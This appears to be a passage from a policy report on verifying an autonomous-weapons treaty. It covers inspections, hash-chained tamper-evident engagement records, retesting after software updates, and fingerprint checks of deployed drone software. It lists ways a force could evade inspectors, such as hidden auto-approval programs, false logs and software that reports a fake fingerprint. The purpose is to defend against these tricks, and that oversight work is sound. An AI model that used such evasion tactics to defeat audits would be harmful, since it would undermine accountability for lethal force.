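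Inspectors would learn things an enemy would want to know, such as which disguises fool the drone and how it behaves under jamming. A national body could limit the danger by hiring citizens who already have security clearances and by keeping notes in secure rooms. An international team would include people from countries that might face the weapon, so governments would show the team much less. It might have to settle for watching a demonstration without seeing the code.

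A force that wanted to deceive inspectors could show them a version of the software without the forbidden function, or move that function into a separate program outside the agreed scope of the inspection. For example, the drone's software might wait for approval while a program on the ground approved targets automatically. Inspectors would need authority to examine every step from the first sensor to the strike. They would also need short-notice visits and, as the Safety Board's disputes suggest, a quick way to resolve refusals to cooperate.

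### Records that reveal tampering

An engagement record would contain the facts an investigator needs: who authorised the attack, what that person could see and for how long, the area and time limits, the software version, and what the weapon selected. Deveraux expects that developers may not always be able to explain why an AI system made a particular choice. He suggests that auditing after the event may have to replace explanation, which would make records more important.

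The force holds the records and might want to change them after a bad strike. Cryptography offers a way to expose this. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The system works in three steps:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the first record.
2. It adds that fingerprint to the second record before computing the next one, and continues in this way, so every fingerprint depends on all the earlier records.
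3. It sends the latest fingerprint to the outside body every day.

If the force later alters an old record, the fingerprints from that record onward will no longer match the outside body's copies. The body cannot work out the contents of the records from the fingerprints. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed an arrangement of this kind for a treaty. States would keep their own records and open particular ones if someone alleged a violation.

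An enemy would learn almost nothing from the fingerprints alone, except perhaps how active a unit had been, and sending one at a fixed time each day would hide even that. An opened record may reveal much more, including where a unit was, what its sensors could detect and how its commanders think. The outside body could let investigators with security clearance read the record during a campaign and publish nothing until the campaign was over.

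Sealing a record proves that nobody changed it later, but the record may have been false from the start. Someone could log in under a colleague's name, or a program could press the approval button after a plausible delay. A force could also leave an attack out altogether. Inspectors could look for missing records by comparing the records with weapon stocks. If a unit received 100 drones and has 60 left, records should account for the other 40. Planting lorries among the targets would help to expose automatic approval, because a program that approves everything would approve them too.

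Jamming can leave a gap in the records without anyone concealing anything, because it can prevent the drone from transmitting its log before it explodes. The ground station can still seal the first part of the record before launch, including the search area, the time limit and the evidence the operator had. Investigators could then judge whether the decision to launch was reasonable, even if they never learned why the drone selected a particular vehicle.

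### Testing again after updates

A test result applies only to the version of the software tested. If the Army retrained the drone to recognise launchers under camouflage nets, testers could repeat the earlier trials to see whether anything had got worse, then add new ones with nets. Comparing the two versions would show what the update had changed, which is more useful than an assurance that the update was minor.

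A force that updated its software monthly and had to meet the 0.1% standard each time would need 35,940 error-free trials a year. Testers could run most of these on recorded images and use a smaller number of live flights to check that the recordings were realistic. They could also match the test to the change, with a brief check for a new map format and the full set of trials for new recognition software. Otherwise the Army might delay an update that fixed a dangerous fault because full testing was too burdensome.

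Publishing the results would give an enemy a list of the drone's weaknesses, and the date of a new test might reveal that the Army had found one. The outside body could publish only whether the weapon had passed and under which standard, and give the details to cleared officials and legislators.

Developers could most easily avoid a new test by describing a large change as a small one or dividing it into many small ones. The outside body should therefore decide which updates need testing and compare the current version with the last one it tested in full, not only with the previous one. It should also keep some trials secret, because developers who knew all the test images could tune the software to them without improving it in the field.

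Finally, inspectors would have to check that units use the version that passed. They could compute the fingerprint of the software on a drone and compare it with that of the tested version, without reading the code. They would need to check only a random sample of drones. If a tenth of a large fleet carried different software, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such drone. But the inspectors would have to choose the drones themselves and read the memory with their own equipment, because the software could be programmed to report the fingerprint they expected.
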